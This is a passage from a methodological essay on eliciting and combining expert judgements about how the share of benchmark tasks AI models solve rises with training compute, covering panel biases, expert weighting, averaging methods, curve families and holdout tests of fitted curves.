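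Giving the model different personas added little variety. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Using five personas is therefore closer to asking one expert five times than to asking a panel. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians near known baselines but diverged from them further from those baselines, where Claude Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates and GPT-5.1 lower ones. The choice of language model would therefore matter most at the levels furthest from existing models, which is where a compute curve is most needed.

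Simulated panels are more useful for testing the question. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels estimated ransom payments below the figure for attacks without AI. Lorenz and Fritz traced this to the briefing, which listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment when a victim does pay. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. Testing a compute question on a few language models could catch this sort of ambiguity before it wastes the human experts' time.

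### Who to ask, and how their answers go wrong

According to Hemming and colleagues, age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. They would admit anyone who can understand the questions, and seek people with different backgrounds. They aim for 10 to 20 participants, although the evidence suggests that having more than 6 to 12 people adds little.

To understand a compute question, an expert needs to know how models changed with earlier increases in scale and be able to judge the tasks. Few people can do both. Researchers who train large models know the most about scale, but their employers may not let them share it, and some have a financial interest in the answer. Specialists in the tasks may know little about training. A panel can include both groups, so that they inform each other in the discussion, along with people who are skilled at forecasting. *Forecasting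 LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked how hypothetical AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic, recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Only results from real models can show whether any of these groups is accurate about AI.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind, is one of the three biases that matter most for a compute curve. An expert who starts with 10% at 10^25 FLOP and works upwards may raise each answer too little, which makes the curve too low and too flat. Starting with 90% at 10^29 FLOP and working downwards would also flatten the curve, but leave it too high. If half the panel starts at each end, the gap between the two groups' curves shows how strong the effect is. Background material can also act as an anchor, so under the IDEA guide, experts don't see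 it until the discussion. For a compute question, this material would include charts of past benchmark scores.

Overconfidence is harder to detect when nobody knows the right answers. SaferAI looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's mean, as they should if they take the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but for individual experts it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts evidently gave narrow ranges far from everyone else's. They may have been right and the rest of the group wrong, but we can't assume their confidence was justified.

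Shared sources are the most serious problem because adding more experts doesn't solve it. Most people who think about AI scaling have read the same papers and seen the same charts, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If n experts' errors have equal variance and each pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. The correlation is unknown in practice, but the forecaster can ask experts what they based their answers on and recruit people who draw on different evidence.

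### Equal weights or performance weights

The simplest way to combine answers is to give every expert the same weight. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion improved both. But *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) argues that equal weights treat everyone as equally knowledgeable, which is rarely true. Letting experts set their own weights would be worse, because it favours overconfident experts, and women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men rate theirs.

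Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the 1980s and 1990s, weights experts by their performance on a test. Along with the questions of interest, they answer seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified version with ten seed questions and 80% intervals, a well-calibrated expert's intervals should contain the truth about eight times. An expert with only four hits would score about 0.006, because a well-calibrated expert would get four or fewer only 0.6% of the time. A second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose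 accuracy score falls below a threshold gets no weight.

The results of such tests are a strong argument for using them. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had an accuracy score below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. The performance-weighted combination had the best overall score in 26 of the studies, and the equally weighted combination had the best in three. That comparison favours performance weights, because analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the combinations. Performance weights still did better than equal weights when analysts set them on some of the seed questions and tested them on the others.

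However, weighting experts by their answers to seed questions often gives all the weight to a single expert in practice, as *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out. The forecaster is then relying on one person's judgement instead of a panel's. Seed questions also add work. An elicitation for a medical trial, described in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), used ten seed questions to weight three neurologists' answers about five quantities.

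For compute curves, seed questions are also limited to models that already exist, because their answers must be known. A forecaster could ask experts to estimate the unpublished scores of several recent models with known training compute. But the experts who know today's models best may be no better than others at judging a model trained with a thousand times more compute. Unless someone shows that this skill carries over, equal weights seem safer for the higher compute levels, with a few seed questions to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

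### Averaging points, curves or parameters

Even with equal weights, "the average of the experts" can mean several things. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both expect models to go from solving almost none of the tasks to almost all of them within about two orders of magnitude. Ana thinks models will solve half the tasks at 10^26 FLOP, and Ben thinks this will take 10^28. Each belief is a logistic curve,

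p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint and k is the slope, the rise in the logit per order of magnitude. Both slopes are 4, and the midpoints are 26 and 28.

The forecaster could average the experts' answers at the five compute levels and fit a new logistic curve to the averages. A least-squares fit gives a midpoint of 27 and a slope of only about 1.3. The forecaster could also average the two experts' curves at every level of compute, without fitting a new one. Averaging the curves' parameters instead gives a midpoint of 27 and a slope of 4.

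| Training compute | Ana | Ben | Points averaged, then fitted | Curves averaged | Parameters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50% | 0% | 21% | 25% | 2% |
| 10^26.5 FLOP | 88% | 0% | 34% | 44% | 12% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^27.5 FLOP | 100% | 12% | 66% | 56% | 88% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 100% | 50% | 79% | 75% | 98% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 100% | 98% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

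All three methods give 50% at 10^27 FLOP, but their results differ almost everywhere else. Averaging the points produces a gentle rise over four orders of magnitude, which neither Ana nor Ben expects. Averaging the curves produces one that rises, nearly levels off around 50% between Ana's threshold and Ben's, and then rises again. Averaging the parameters keeps the steepness they agree on but puts the threshold where neither of them put it. Models would solve 80% of the tasks at about 10^27.3 FLOP with averaged parameters and at about 10^28.1 with averaged curves, a difference of roughly a year at the recent growth rate of compute.

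Averaging parameters makes sense if Ana and Ben are making noisy guesses at the same threshold and the truth probably lies between them. It makes less sense if they have different theories and one of them is right. The result also depends on how the forecaster writes the curve. If one expert's slope were 1 and the other's 4, the average slope would be 2.5. But the forecaster could just as well describe steepness by how many orders of magnitude of compute it takes to raise the logit by one. The experts' values would then be 1 and 0.25, and their average, 0.625, corresponds to a slope of 1.6.

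Averaging ranges causes the same problem. Suppose that at 10^27 FLOP Ana's 80% interval is 93% to 99% and Ben's is 1% to 7%. IDEA studies usually average the bounds, which gives 47% to 53%, a very confident forecast of something both experts consider practically impossible. If the forecaster instead combines Ana's and Ben's probability distributions with equal weight, the 80% interval runs from just over 1% to just under 99%. Hemming and colleagues still recommend averaging the bounds because it is simple, but they acknowledge that it did worse than combining distributions in two large comparisons.

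If a larger panel's curves all have the same slope, the median answer at every level of compute is that of the expert with the middle threshold. The median curve is therefore as steep as the individual ones and does not show the experts' disagreement about where the threshold lies.

SaferAI's solution is to keep each expert's beliefs together. Its simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every parameter of the risk model from that person's answers. To do the same with compute curves, a forecaster would pick Ana or Ben at random, draw a whole curve from that expert's range, and repeat this thousands of times. Half the simulated curves would rise sharply near 10^26 FLOP and half near 10^28. Their average would be the stepped curve in the table, but the forecaster would still know that nobody on the panel expects progress to follow that curve.

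## Fitting a curve to the elicited points

A forecaster may want to know what share of the tasks a model could solve at 10^27.5 FLOP, which falls between two of the expert's answers, or at 10^30 FLOP, which is beyond the last one. A fitted curve gives both values, but it adds assumptions the expert never stated, and these affect the estimates most beyond the last answer.

### The logistic curve as a straight line

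The last section described a logistic curve by its midpoint and slope. For fitting, it is easier to write the same curve as a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(p) = a + b(log10 C − 27)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, C is training compute in FLOP, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)). The bracket is zero at 10^27 FLOP, so a is the logit at that level of compute. If a is 0, the model solves half the tasks there, and if a is 1, it solves 73%. The slope b is the rise in the logit with each tenfold increase in compute. Each such increase multiplies the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, by e^b. The midpoint, where the model solves half the tasks, is at log10 C = 27 − a/b.

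Subtracting 27 doesn't change the curve, but it makes the intercept, *a*, easier to interpret. The textbook chapter *Chapter 12 Bayesian Multiple Regression and Logistic Models* explains that the intercept of a logistic regression is the log odds where the input variable is zero. Without the subtraction, *a* would be the log odds for a model trained with a single operation. In the running example it would be −29.7, which no expert could check.

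The forecaster fits the curve to three of the expert's answers, 10% at 10^25 FLOP, 50% at 10^27 and 90% at 10^29, and keeps the other two for a test. The logits of the three fitted answers are −2.20, 0 and 2.20. They rise by 4.39 over four orders of magnitude, so b is 1.10 and a is 0. Since e^1.10 is 3, the odds triple with each tenfold increase in compute. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10^25, even at 10^27 and 9 to 1 at 10^29.

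Even with a constant b, the gain in percentage points varies along the curve. At its midpoint, a logistic curve rises at a rate of b/4 per order of magnitude of compute, which is about 27 points here. From 10^29 to 10^30, tripling the odds adds only six points, because few unsolved tasks remain. A forecaster can also use b to check for implausible answers. For example, a b of 5 would take a model from solving under 1% of the tasks to solving 50% in one order of magnitude.

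### When the points do not lie on the line

The line passes through all three points only because the invented answers are symmetrical. If the expert had said 60% at 10^27, no logistic curve would match all three, and the forecaster would need a compromise. Forecasters usually use least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the answers. On the logit scale, this would leave b at 1.10 and raise a to 0.14, giving fitted values of 11%, 53% and 91%.

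The fitted curve depends on whether the forecaster measures misses in percentage points or logits. In percentage points, a curve value of 95% for an answer of 90% is as bad a miss as 55% for an answer of 50%. On the logit scale, the first miss is almost four times as large as the second, because it halves the share of unsolved tasks. Percentage points make sense if the expert's answers are about equally precise everywhere, and logits if they are more precise near 0% and 100%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so the forecaster can't use least squares on the logit scale without first altering that answer.

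### What other curves imply beyond the last point

Several other kinds of curve pass through or near the same three points. If a kind of curve can't match all three exactly, the table below gives its least-squares fit, with errors measured in percentage points.

| Curve | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 | 10^30 | 10^31 | Compute needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10% | 50% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 10^31.2 FLOP |
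| Logistic with a 95% ceiling | 9% | 51% | 88% | 93% | 94% | No amount |
| Gompertz | 7% | 53% | 86% | 93% | 96% | 10^32.8 FLOP |
| Power law for the unsolved share | 8% | 58% | 81% | 87% | 91% | 10^36.5 FLOP |
| Monotone interpolation | 10% | 50% | 90% | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some tasks have wrong answer keys or need something that more compute can't supply. The forecaster replaces p/(1−p) in the formula with p/(L−p), where L is the ceiling. A ceiling of 95% barely changes the curve within the range of the elicited answers. Beyond that range, the ordinary logistic curve keeps rising toward 100%, while the curve with the ceiling has almost stopped rising by 10^31.

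The Gompertz curve is an S-curve that rises quickly from the bottom and approaches the top slowly. Its formula is p = exp(−e^(−(α + βx))), where x is log10 C − 27 and α and β are fitted. Near the top, each tenfold increase in compute removes about half of the remaining failures, compared with about two-thirds on the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve would therefore suit a set of tasks in which the last few are much harder than the rest.

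With a power law for the unsolved share, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the remaining failures, here about a third. This curve fits the three answers worst, though it may appeal because scaling laws for training loss have the same form. Its unsolved share passes 100% not far below 10^25 FLOP and reaches 136% at 10^24. A power law for the solved share has the same problem at high compute, reaching 136% at 10^30. Power laws are better suited to measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can handle.

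Near the top of the logistic and Gompertz curves, the failure rate also falls roughly as a power law in compute. The first, third and fourth curves in the table therefore differ there mainly in how fast the failure rate falls, which three answers between 10% and 90% do little to determine. The curves look similar at 10^29, but the compute they imply is needed for 99% differs by more than five orders of magnitude.

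Monotone interpolation joins the answers with straight lines, or with smooth curves that never fall. It suits a forecaster who only needs values between the answers and does not want to impose a shape. Outside the range of the answers, it needs an extra rule. Holding the last value would keep the share at 90% at all higher levels of compute, and extending the last line would bring it to 110% at 10^30.

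The forecaster could separate the curves better by asking the expert about 10^31 FLOP than by asking about another point in the middle of the range. It would also help to ask what share of the tasks would stay unsolved however much compute the developer used. The second part of the proposed question already allows "no amount" as an answer for 75% of the tasks, and an expert who gives that answer believes the ceiling is below 75%. To detect a ceiling of 95%, the forecaster would have to ask about a share above 95%.

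### Parameters and points

A curve with only a and b to adjust can miss one of the three answers. If the forecaster also fits the ceiling, the curve has three parameters for three answers and will normally pass through all of them, whatever the expert believes.

In the running example, the fitted ceiling is exactly 100%. If the expert had said 80% at 10^29 instead of 90%, the curve would still match all three answers perfectly, but its ceiling would be 85%. An answer of 95% would also give a perfect fit, with an impossible ceiling of 108%. Changing one answer by five or ten points, which is well within most people's uncertainty, can therefore determine whether the forecast is that models will solve nearly all the tasks or leave a seventh of them unsolved. Because the curve fits perfectly in each case, the fit is not evidence for either forecast.

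It is therefore safer to fix the ceiling in advance, for example by checking the answer key for errors, or to elicit enough points near the top of the curve to estimate it. Adding a squared term in log compute introduces an extra parameter, just as a free ceiling does, and the curve can also turn downwards beyond the last elicited point.

### From ranges to a distribution over curves

So far the fit has used only the expert's middle estimates. The expert also gave a range at each level, so many curves fit the answers, some better than others. The forecaster therefore needs a probability distribution over a and b, called a prior because it describes beliefs before any new data arrive.

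Few people could say directly what they believe about a and b, and giving them vague distributions can make extreme shares likely. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, cite an example in which the intercept and slope each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 25. Applied to a in the compute curve, this distribution gives an 85% chance that the share solved at 10^27 FLOP is either below 1% or above 99%. To make all shares equally likely there, a would need a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of only about 1.8.

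In 1996, Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson proposed asking experts about the outcome instead of the curve's parameters. Their method, the conditional means prior, starts from an expert's beliefs about the average outcome at a few chosen input values. Two values are enough for a curve with two parameters. The method treats these beliefs as independent and derives a prior on the parameters from them.

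An example in the textbook chapter relates married women's employment in the 1970s to the rest of their family's income. The analyst believes that the share of women in work is probably near 10% at an income of $20,000 and near 70% at $80,000, and puts a distribution around each figure. Any pair of shares drawn from these two distributions determines one logistic curve, so drawing thousands of pairs gives thousands of curves, which represent the prior.

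The calculation for compute is the same. If y1 and y2 are the logits at 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, then

b = (y2 − y1)/4

a = (y1 + y2)/2

Suppose the expert's uncertainty about each logit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 80% intervals are then 6% to 17% at 10^25 FLOP and 83% to 94% at 10^29, narrower than the ranges in the earlier rescaling example. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.5/√2, or 0.35, for a and 0.18 for b. The 80% interval for b runs from 0.87 to 1.33, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by between 2.4 and 3.8.

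| Training compute | Standard deviation of the logit | 80% interval for the share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.50 | 6% to 17% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.35 | 39% to 61% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 0.50 | 83% to 94% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 0.64 | 92% to 98% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 0.79 | 97% to 99.6% |

On the logit scale, the uncertainty is smallest in the middle, where the curve's value is the average of two independent judgements. If one is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel. A direct answer at 10^27 with the same standard deviation of 0.5 would give an interval of 35% to 65%, whereas the two outer answers imply 39% to 61%.

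Outside the elicited range, the errors grow. The logit at 10^31 is 1.5 times y2 minus half of y1, so an error in y2, the logit at 10^29, is multiplied by 1.5. The table's intervals get narrower in percentage points only because the shares are close to 100%. For the share of unsolved tasks, the top of the interval is about three times the bottom at 10^29 and more than seven times the bottom at 10^31.

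These intervals also depend on the assumption that the curve is logistic. At 10^31 FLOP, the Gompertz curve, the power law and the curve with a 95% ceiling all lie below the 80% interval. A forecaster who is unsure of the shape should therefore give each family of curves some probability and draw curves from all of them. Otherwise the intervals will be too narrow where the forecast depends most on the shape.

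The elicited levels should also be far apart. If they were only one order of magnitude apart, with the same uncertainty in each answer, the standard deviation of b would be 0.71 instead of 0.18. Wide spacing also makes the assumption of independence more reasonable, according to Hosack's guide to software for this kind of elicitation, *Indirect prior elicitation for generalised linear models with R package indirect*.

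### More answers than parameters

The package accepts more elicited points than the curve has parameters. It turns each range into a normal distribution on the logit scale and combines them by weighted least squares, giving narrower ranges more weight. Hosack also recommends asking for more numbers than necessary within each range, such as a median as well as two bounds. The expert can then see where the fitted distribution misses an answer and correct either the answer or the distribution.

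However, more points can give a false sense of precision. If the expert adds an answer of 50% at 10^27, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula reduces the standard deviation of a from 0.35 to 0.29, because it treats the same person's third answer as independent evidence. The calculated uncertainty depends only on the compute levels and the widths of the ranges, so it would be the same if the third answer were 80% and the line missed all three points. The forecaster has to check separately how far the line is from the points.

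### When one answer depends on another

An expert who overestimates models at 10^25 FLOP probably overestimates them at 10^29 too, perhaps because the tasks are harder than they look. Such errors are correlated, so they don't cancel out. In *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023), the expert therefore also answers questions about how one judgement would affect another, giving a single number each time because people are poor at judging joint probabilities.

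For the compute curve, the forecaster might ask, "If a test showed that the best model trained with 10^25 FLOP solves 17% of the tasks, what would your middle estimate for 10^29 be?" If the expert stays at 90%, the judgements are independent. If she moves to 93%, her logit at 10^29 has risen by 0.39 in response to a rise of 0.61 at 10^25. Because the two logits have the same standard deviation, the ratio of these changes, 0.64, is their correlation.

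With that correlation, the interval at 10^27 widens from 39–61% to 36–64%. The slope becomes more certain, because an error that raises both ends equally doesn't change it, and the standard deviation of the logit at 10^31 falls from 0.79 to 0.62. Assuming independence here would make the curve look too certain in the middle and too uncertain beyond the last answer.

Even with a perfect correlation, the interval at 10^27 could be no wider than 35–65%. If the expert gives a wider range when asked about it directly, she must think progress might not follow a straight line on the logit scale. The forecaster can therefore learn something about the shape of the curve from her middle range that he could not learn from the two outer ranges.

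The hypothetical value should not be too surprising, so Hosack suggests taking it from one end of the range the expert has already given. With more than two compute levels, the forecaster adds hypothetical results one at a time, so the expert never has to forget an earlier one. Five levels would require up to ten of these questions, but the forecaster can stop after the first four, which all depend on one hypothetical result, and treat the remaining dependence as zero.

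Hosack tried the method with an expert on seagrass in an Australian bay. The curve gave the probability of finding seagrass at a point, on the logit scale, with the logarithm of dissolved nitrogen as one of two inputs. It included a squared term because the expert expected little seagrass at very low or very high nitrogen levels. Hosack compared the full prior with one that left out all the dependence between answers, and found evidence against the simpler prior that a conventional scale rates as "substantial". The test involved only one expert and a different subject, but the dependence arises because a shared misjudgement affects every answer, and this applies at least as much to compute.

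### Curve fitting in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys provide the most experience with fitting curves to a few elicited points per person. They elicit three points from each person and ask about dates instead of compute. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by least squares and then averaged the fitted probabilities for each year. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers, has two parameters and usually has a long right tail. *Forecasting Transformative AI* used the same fitting procedure.

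Analysts also need a rule for answers that fall, because a rising curve cannot represent them. *Forecasting AI Progress* excluded 12 responses because their probabilities did not increase with time. In a small panel on compute, asking the expert about such an answer would be better than discarding it, since it may be a slip or a misreading of the question.

Adamczewski examined the fits in the 2023 round. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of a person's three answers but not usually the third. The typical fit was acceptable, but in more than 15% of cases least squares produced a very poor one, because it tended to match two answers closely and miss the third by a wide margin. The badly fitted answer was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it practically certain by then, with odds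 777 times as high as the respondent's.

This happens because squared error treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%. Adamczewski proposes minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's value at the same point. The penalty becomes very large if q approaches 0% or 100% and p does not, so the fit can't ignore an answer near either end. Unlike least squares on logits, it can also handle answers of exactly 0% or 100%. He also tried interpolated distributions that pass through all three answers. He sees no strong theoretical reason for any particular family here, and the respondents, who had only typed numbers into boxes, never saw the curves that the analysts drew for them.

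Yet these changes had little effect on the combined forecast, which was almost the same for gamma, Weibull and interpolated distributions under either measure of error. Adamczewski suggests that most individual fits were good enough that the bad ones did not matter, but he does not fully understand why the effect was so small.

This offers little reassurance for compute forecasts. One poorly fitted curve matters less among hundreds than in a panel of ten, and it matters most when there is only one expert. The surveys also covered probabilities across most of the range, whereas a compute forecast may need values well beyond the highest level in the question, where the curve families in the earlier table give different values.

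The method of combining respondents' forecasts made a much larger difference. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median of the respondents' probabilities started below the mean and later overtook it, so the median forecast is more confident. The gap is widest for the automation of all occupations. In 2100, many respondents' fitted curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%. By 2500 most are near 100%, but a minority with very low probabilities still keeps the mean down. The earlier method gave this milestone an 80% chance by 2843. Adamczewski's summary, which uses the median and pools the questions about tasks and occupations, reaches 80% in 2103, though some of that difference comes from the pooling. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each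 year or the median year at each probability.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging logits. A forecaster who averages a and b across a panel is using this method, perhaps without noticing. It gives extreme answers a lot of influence. Averaging probabilities of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% hardly changes the result. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same replacement lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the person who said 0.1% has grounds for such confidence. Adamczewski could not use the method on the survey, because so many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% that a single one could decide the result. Logistic curves from two experts who expect sharp thresholds at different levels of compute would cause a milder version of the same problem.

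The published plots also showed a 95% confidence interval for the mean as a band around the average curve. The analysts calculated it by resampling the respondents, and it is narrow because there were so many respondents. Adamczewski replaced it with a band containing the middle half of individual curves. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that band runs from 1% to 60%. A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole plot.

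## Testing the curve on elicited points left out of the fit

The forecaster fitted the logistic curve to the expert's answers at 10^25, 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP, leaving her answers at 10^26 and 10^28 to test it. The curve gives 25% at 10^26 and 75% at 10^28. The expert said 25% and 60%, so the errors are 0 and 15 percentage points.

A 15-point error matters less if the expert was unsure. At 10^28 FLOP, the curve gives 75% and the expert gave 60%, a difference of 0.69 on the logit scale, or a factor of two in the odds of solving a task. If her answer there is as uncertain as the ones at 10^25 and 10^29, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, her 80% interval runs from 44% to 74%, and the curve's value is just outside it. The curve reaches 60% at about 10^27.4 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute that the expert thinks necessary.

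The forecaster should decide which answers to hold out before seeing any of them. If he had held out only the answer at 10^26 and fitted the curve to the other four, the curve would have given 23% at 10^26. That is within two percentage points of the answer he held out, so he would have missed the disagreement at 10^28.

### A baseline to beat

A curve should at least predict the held-out answers better than a simple rule. The simplest rule ignores compute and predicts the average of the other answers. Lorenz and Fritz used such a baseline when they tested simulated panels on real benchmark results. They hid one AI agent's result on a set of cybersecurity tasks, showed the panel the remaining results with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden result. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points,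 compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for the average of the remaining agents' results.

For a compute curve, that baseline is too easy to beat. The average of the three fitted answers is 50%, which misses the held-out answers by 25 and 10 points, and almost any rising curve would do better. A fairer baseline is a straight line, in percentage points, between the fitted answers on either side of each held-out one. It gives 30% at 10^26 and 70% at 10^28, with errors of 5 and 10 points, so its average error is 7.5 points, the same as the logistic curve's. These two answers therefore give the forecaster no reason to prefer the logistic curve to straight lines within the fitted range, though he still needs a curve to go beyond 10^29 FLOP.

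### What to do about the miss

The forecaster should first ask the expert why she expects 60% at 10^28, without telling her that the curve gives 75%. If he tells her, she may move towards 75% simply because it looks like the right answer. She expects a gain of only 10 points between 10^27 and 10^28 and then 30 points between 10^28 and 10^29, so her reason has to explain both. A shortage of training text could explain the small gain, but she would also need to say what ends the shortage by 10^29. Perhaps she thinks only a very large model can generate useful training data for itself.

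The expert may find that she made a mistake, such as assuming end-2026 methods up to 10^28 but picturing a 2030s model, built with the methods of its time, at 10^29. Her 90% for 10^29 is then the answer to correct, even though the test flagged her 60%. Letting her revise is justified if she can name a slip or misreading like this one, but not if her only reason is that her answer doesn't fit the curve.

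Her answer to the second part of the proposed question, about the compute needed to solve 75% of the tasks, would give some independent evidence. An answer of about 10^28.5 FLOP would agree with her estimate of 60% at 10^28 FLOP. An answer of 10^28 FLOP would contradict that estimate and suggest that the 60% was a slip.

If the expert has a good reason for her answers and stands by them, the forecaster should consider another family of curves. The alternatives from the last section hardly help because they all rise too smoothly. Fitted to the same three answers, the Gompertz curve gives about 73% at 10^28, the power law about 72% and the logistic curve with a 95% ceiling about 75%. The sum of two logistic curves, one for tasks that models solve early and one for tasks they solve late, could slow down and then speed up again. But it has five parameters, so it would pass through all five answers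 and leave none to test it with. The forecaster would have to ask about more levels, such as 10^27.5 and 10^28.5, where the original curve gives 63% and 84%. If the expert really expects a slowdown around 10^28, her answers should be below these values. The forecaster could also interpolate between her answers instead of fitting a formula, as long as he doesn't need values beyond 10^29.

If the expert stands by her answer without giving a reason, or is no longer available, the forecaster can keep the simple curve and widen its uncertainty until a miss of this size would be unsurprising. This makes the forecast less precise, but he doesn't have to decide which answer is wrong.

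Refitting the curve to all five answers by least squares on the logit scale gives 10%, 24%, 47%, 71% and 87%. The error at 10^28 falls from 15 points to 11, and the average error over the five answers is under 4 points. However, the expert still thinks 60% is right at 10^28, and the curve now also misses her answers at 10^27 and 10^29, which it used to match. Using all the answers for the final curve is reasonable, because leaving some out discards information. The forecaster should then report the errors from before the refit, since only those test the curve on answers left out of the fit.

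### Testing the ranges

The same test applies to the expert's uncertainty. Her ranges at 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP imply a standard deviation of 0.35 for the logit at 10^27. If she gives an 80% interval of 30% to 70% when asked directly about 10^27, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.66, so the curve greatly understates her uncertainty there.

Correlation between her errors at the two ends could raise the 0.35 to 0.5 at most. If her range is wider than that, she doesn't fully believe the curve is a straight line on the logit scale, as explained in the last section.

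The forecaster can add this doubt to the model as a random departure from the line. Variances of independent errors add, so the departure needs a variance of 0.66² − 0.35², or about 0.31, which gives a standard deviation of 0.56. If the two ends of the line were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 0.43. The miss of 0.69 at 10^28 is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations of a departure that her own range already allows for.

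If the forecaster applies the larger figure at 10^28 as well, the curve's 80% interval there widens from 64–83% to 56–88% and includes her answer of 60%. This is better than simply widening the interval until it includes her answer, because the size of the correction comes from a different answer. But it assumes she is as unsure of the curve's shape at 10^28 as at 10^27.

Both sets of ranges could be too narrow even if they agree. In Lorenz and Fritz's test on real results, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, even though their central estimates were good.

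### Leaving out other answers

The forecaster can also leave out each of the five answers in turn and fit the curve to the other four. The table compares the results with the straight-line baseline, which extends the nearest segment when the missing answer is at one end.

| Answer left out | Expert | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 23% | 30% |
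| 10^27 FLOP | 50% | 46% | 43% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The logistic curve does better here than in the first test. Its average error is about 6 points, against more than 10 for the straight line, and most of the advantage comes from the lowest and highest compute levels. The logistic curve's misfit comes from the answer at 10^28, since the other four answers lie exactly on one logistic curve. The five tests are not independent, though, because any two of them fit the curve to three of the same answers.

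Leaving out a middle answer tests whether the curve has the right shape between levels the expert has considered. This test is enough for a forecaster who only wants to know about 10^27.5 FLOP. Leaving out the highest answer tests whether the curve can predict the expert's answer at a level beyond those in the fit, which is closer to how forecasters use these curves and usually harder. The simulated panels had the same difficulty with real results. On one benchmark, they made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had been shown.

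The answer at the highest compute level can also distinguish between curves that agree at lower levels. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 65% passes within about two points of the expert's first four answers, closer than the ordinary logistic curve does. At 10^29 it gives 64%, and the ordinary curve gives 82%. Her answer of 90% counts strongly against the ceiling, which no test on the middle answers would have shown. Her answer at 10^29 doesn't test whether the curve still matches her beliefs at 10^31.

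With a panel, the forecaster can leave out a whole expert and see how well the others' combined curve predicts that person's answers. This shows how much the forecast depends on who is on the panel. Ana and Ben, the two experts who expect a sharp threshold, are an extreme case. Each one's answers follow a logistic curve perfectly, so a curve fitted to some of them predicts the held-out ones without error. But at 10^27 FLOP Ana expects 98% and Ben expects 2%, so either one's curve would miss the other's answer by 96 percentage points.

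Their case is also a reason to test each expert's curve before averaging. Their averaged answers at 10^25, 10^27 and 10^29 are about 1%, 50% and 99%. A logistic curve through those points gives 9% at 10^26 and 91% at 10^28, while the averaged answers are 25% and 75%. The curve misses by 16 points at both levels, even though each expert's own answers follow a logistic curve exactly. A forecaster who saw only the averages might look for a more complicated curve, not realizing that the misfit comes from disagreement between the two experts.

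### Surplus answers and feedback

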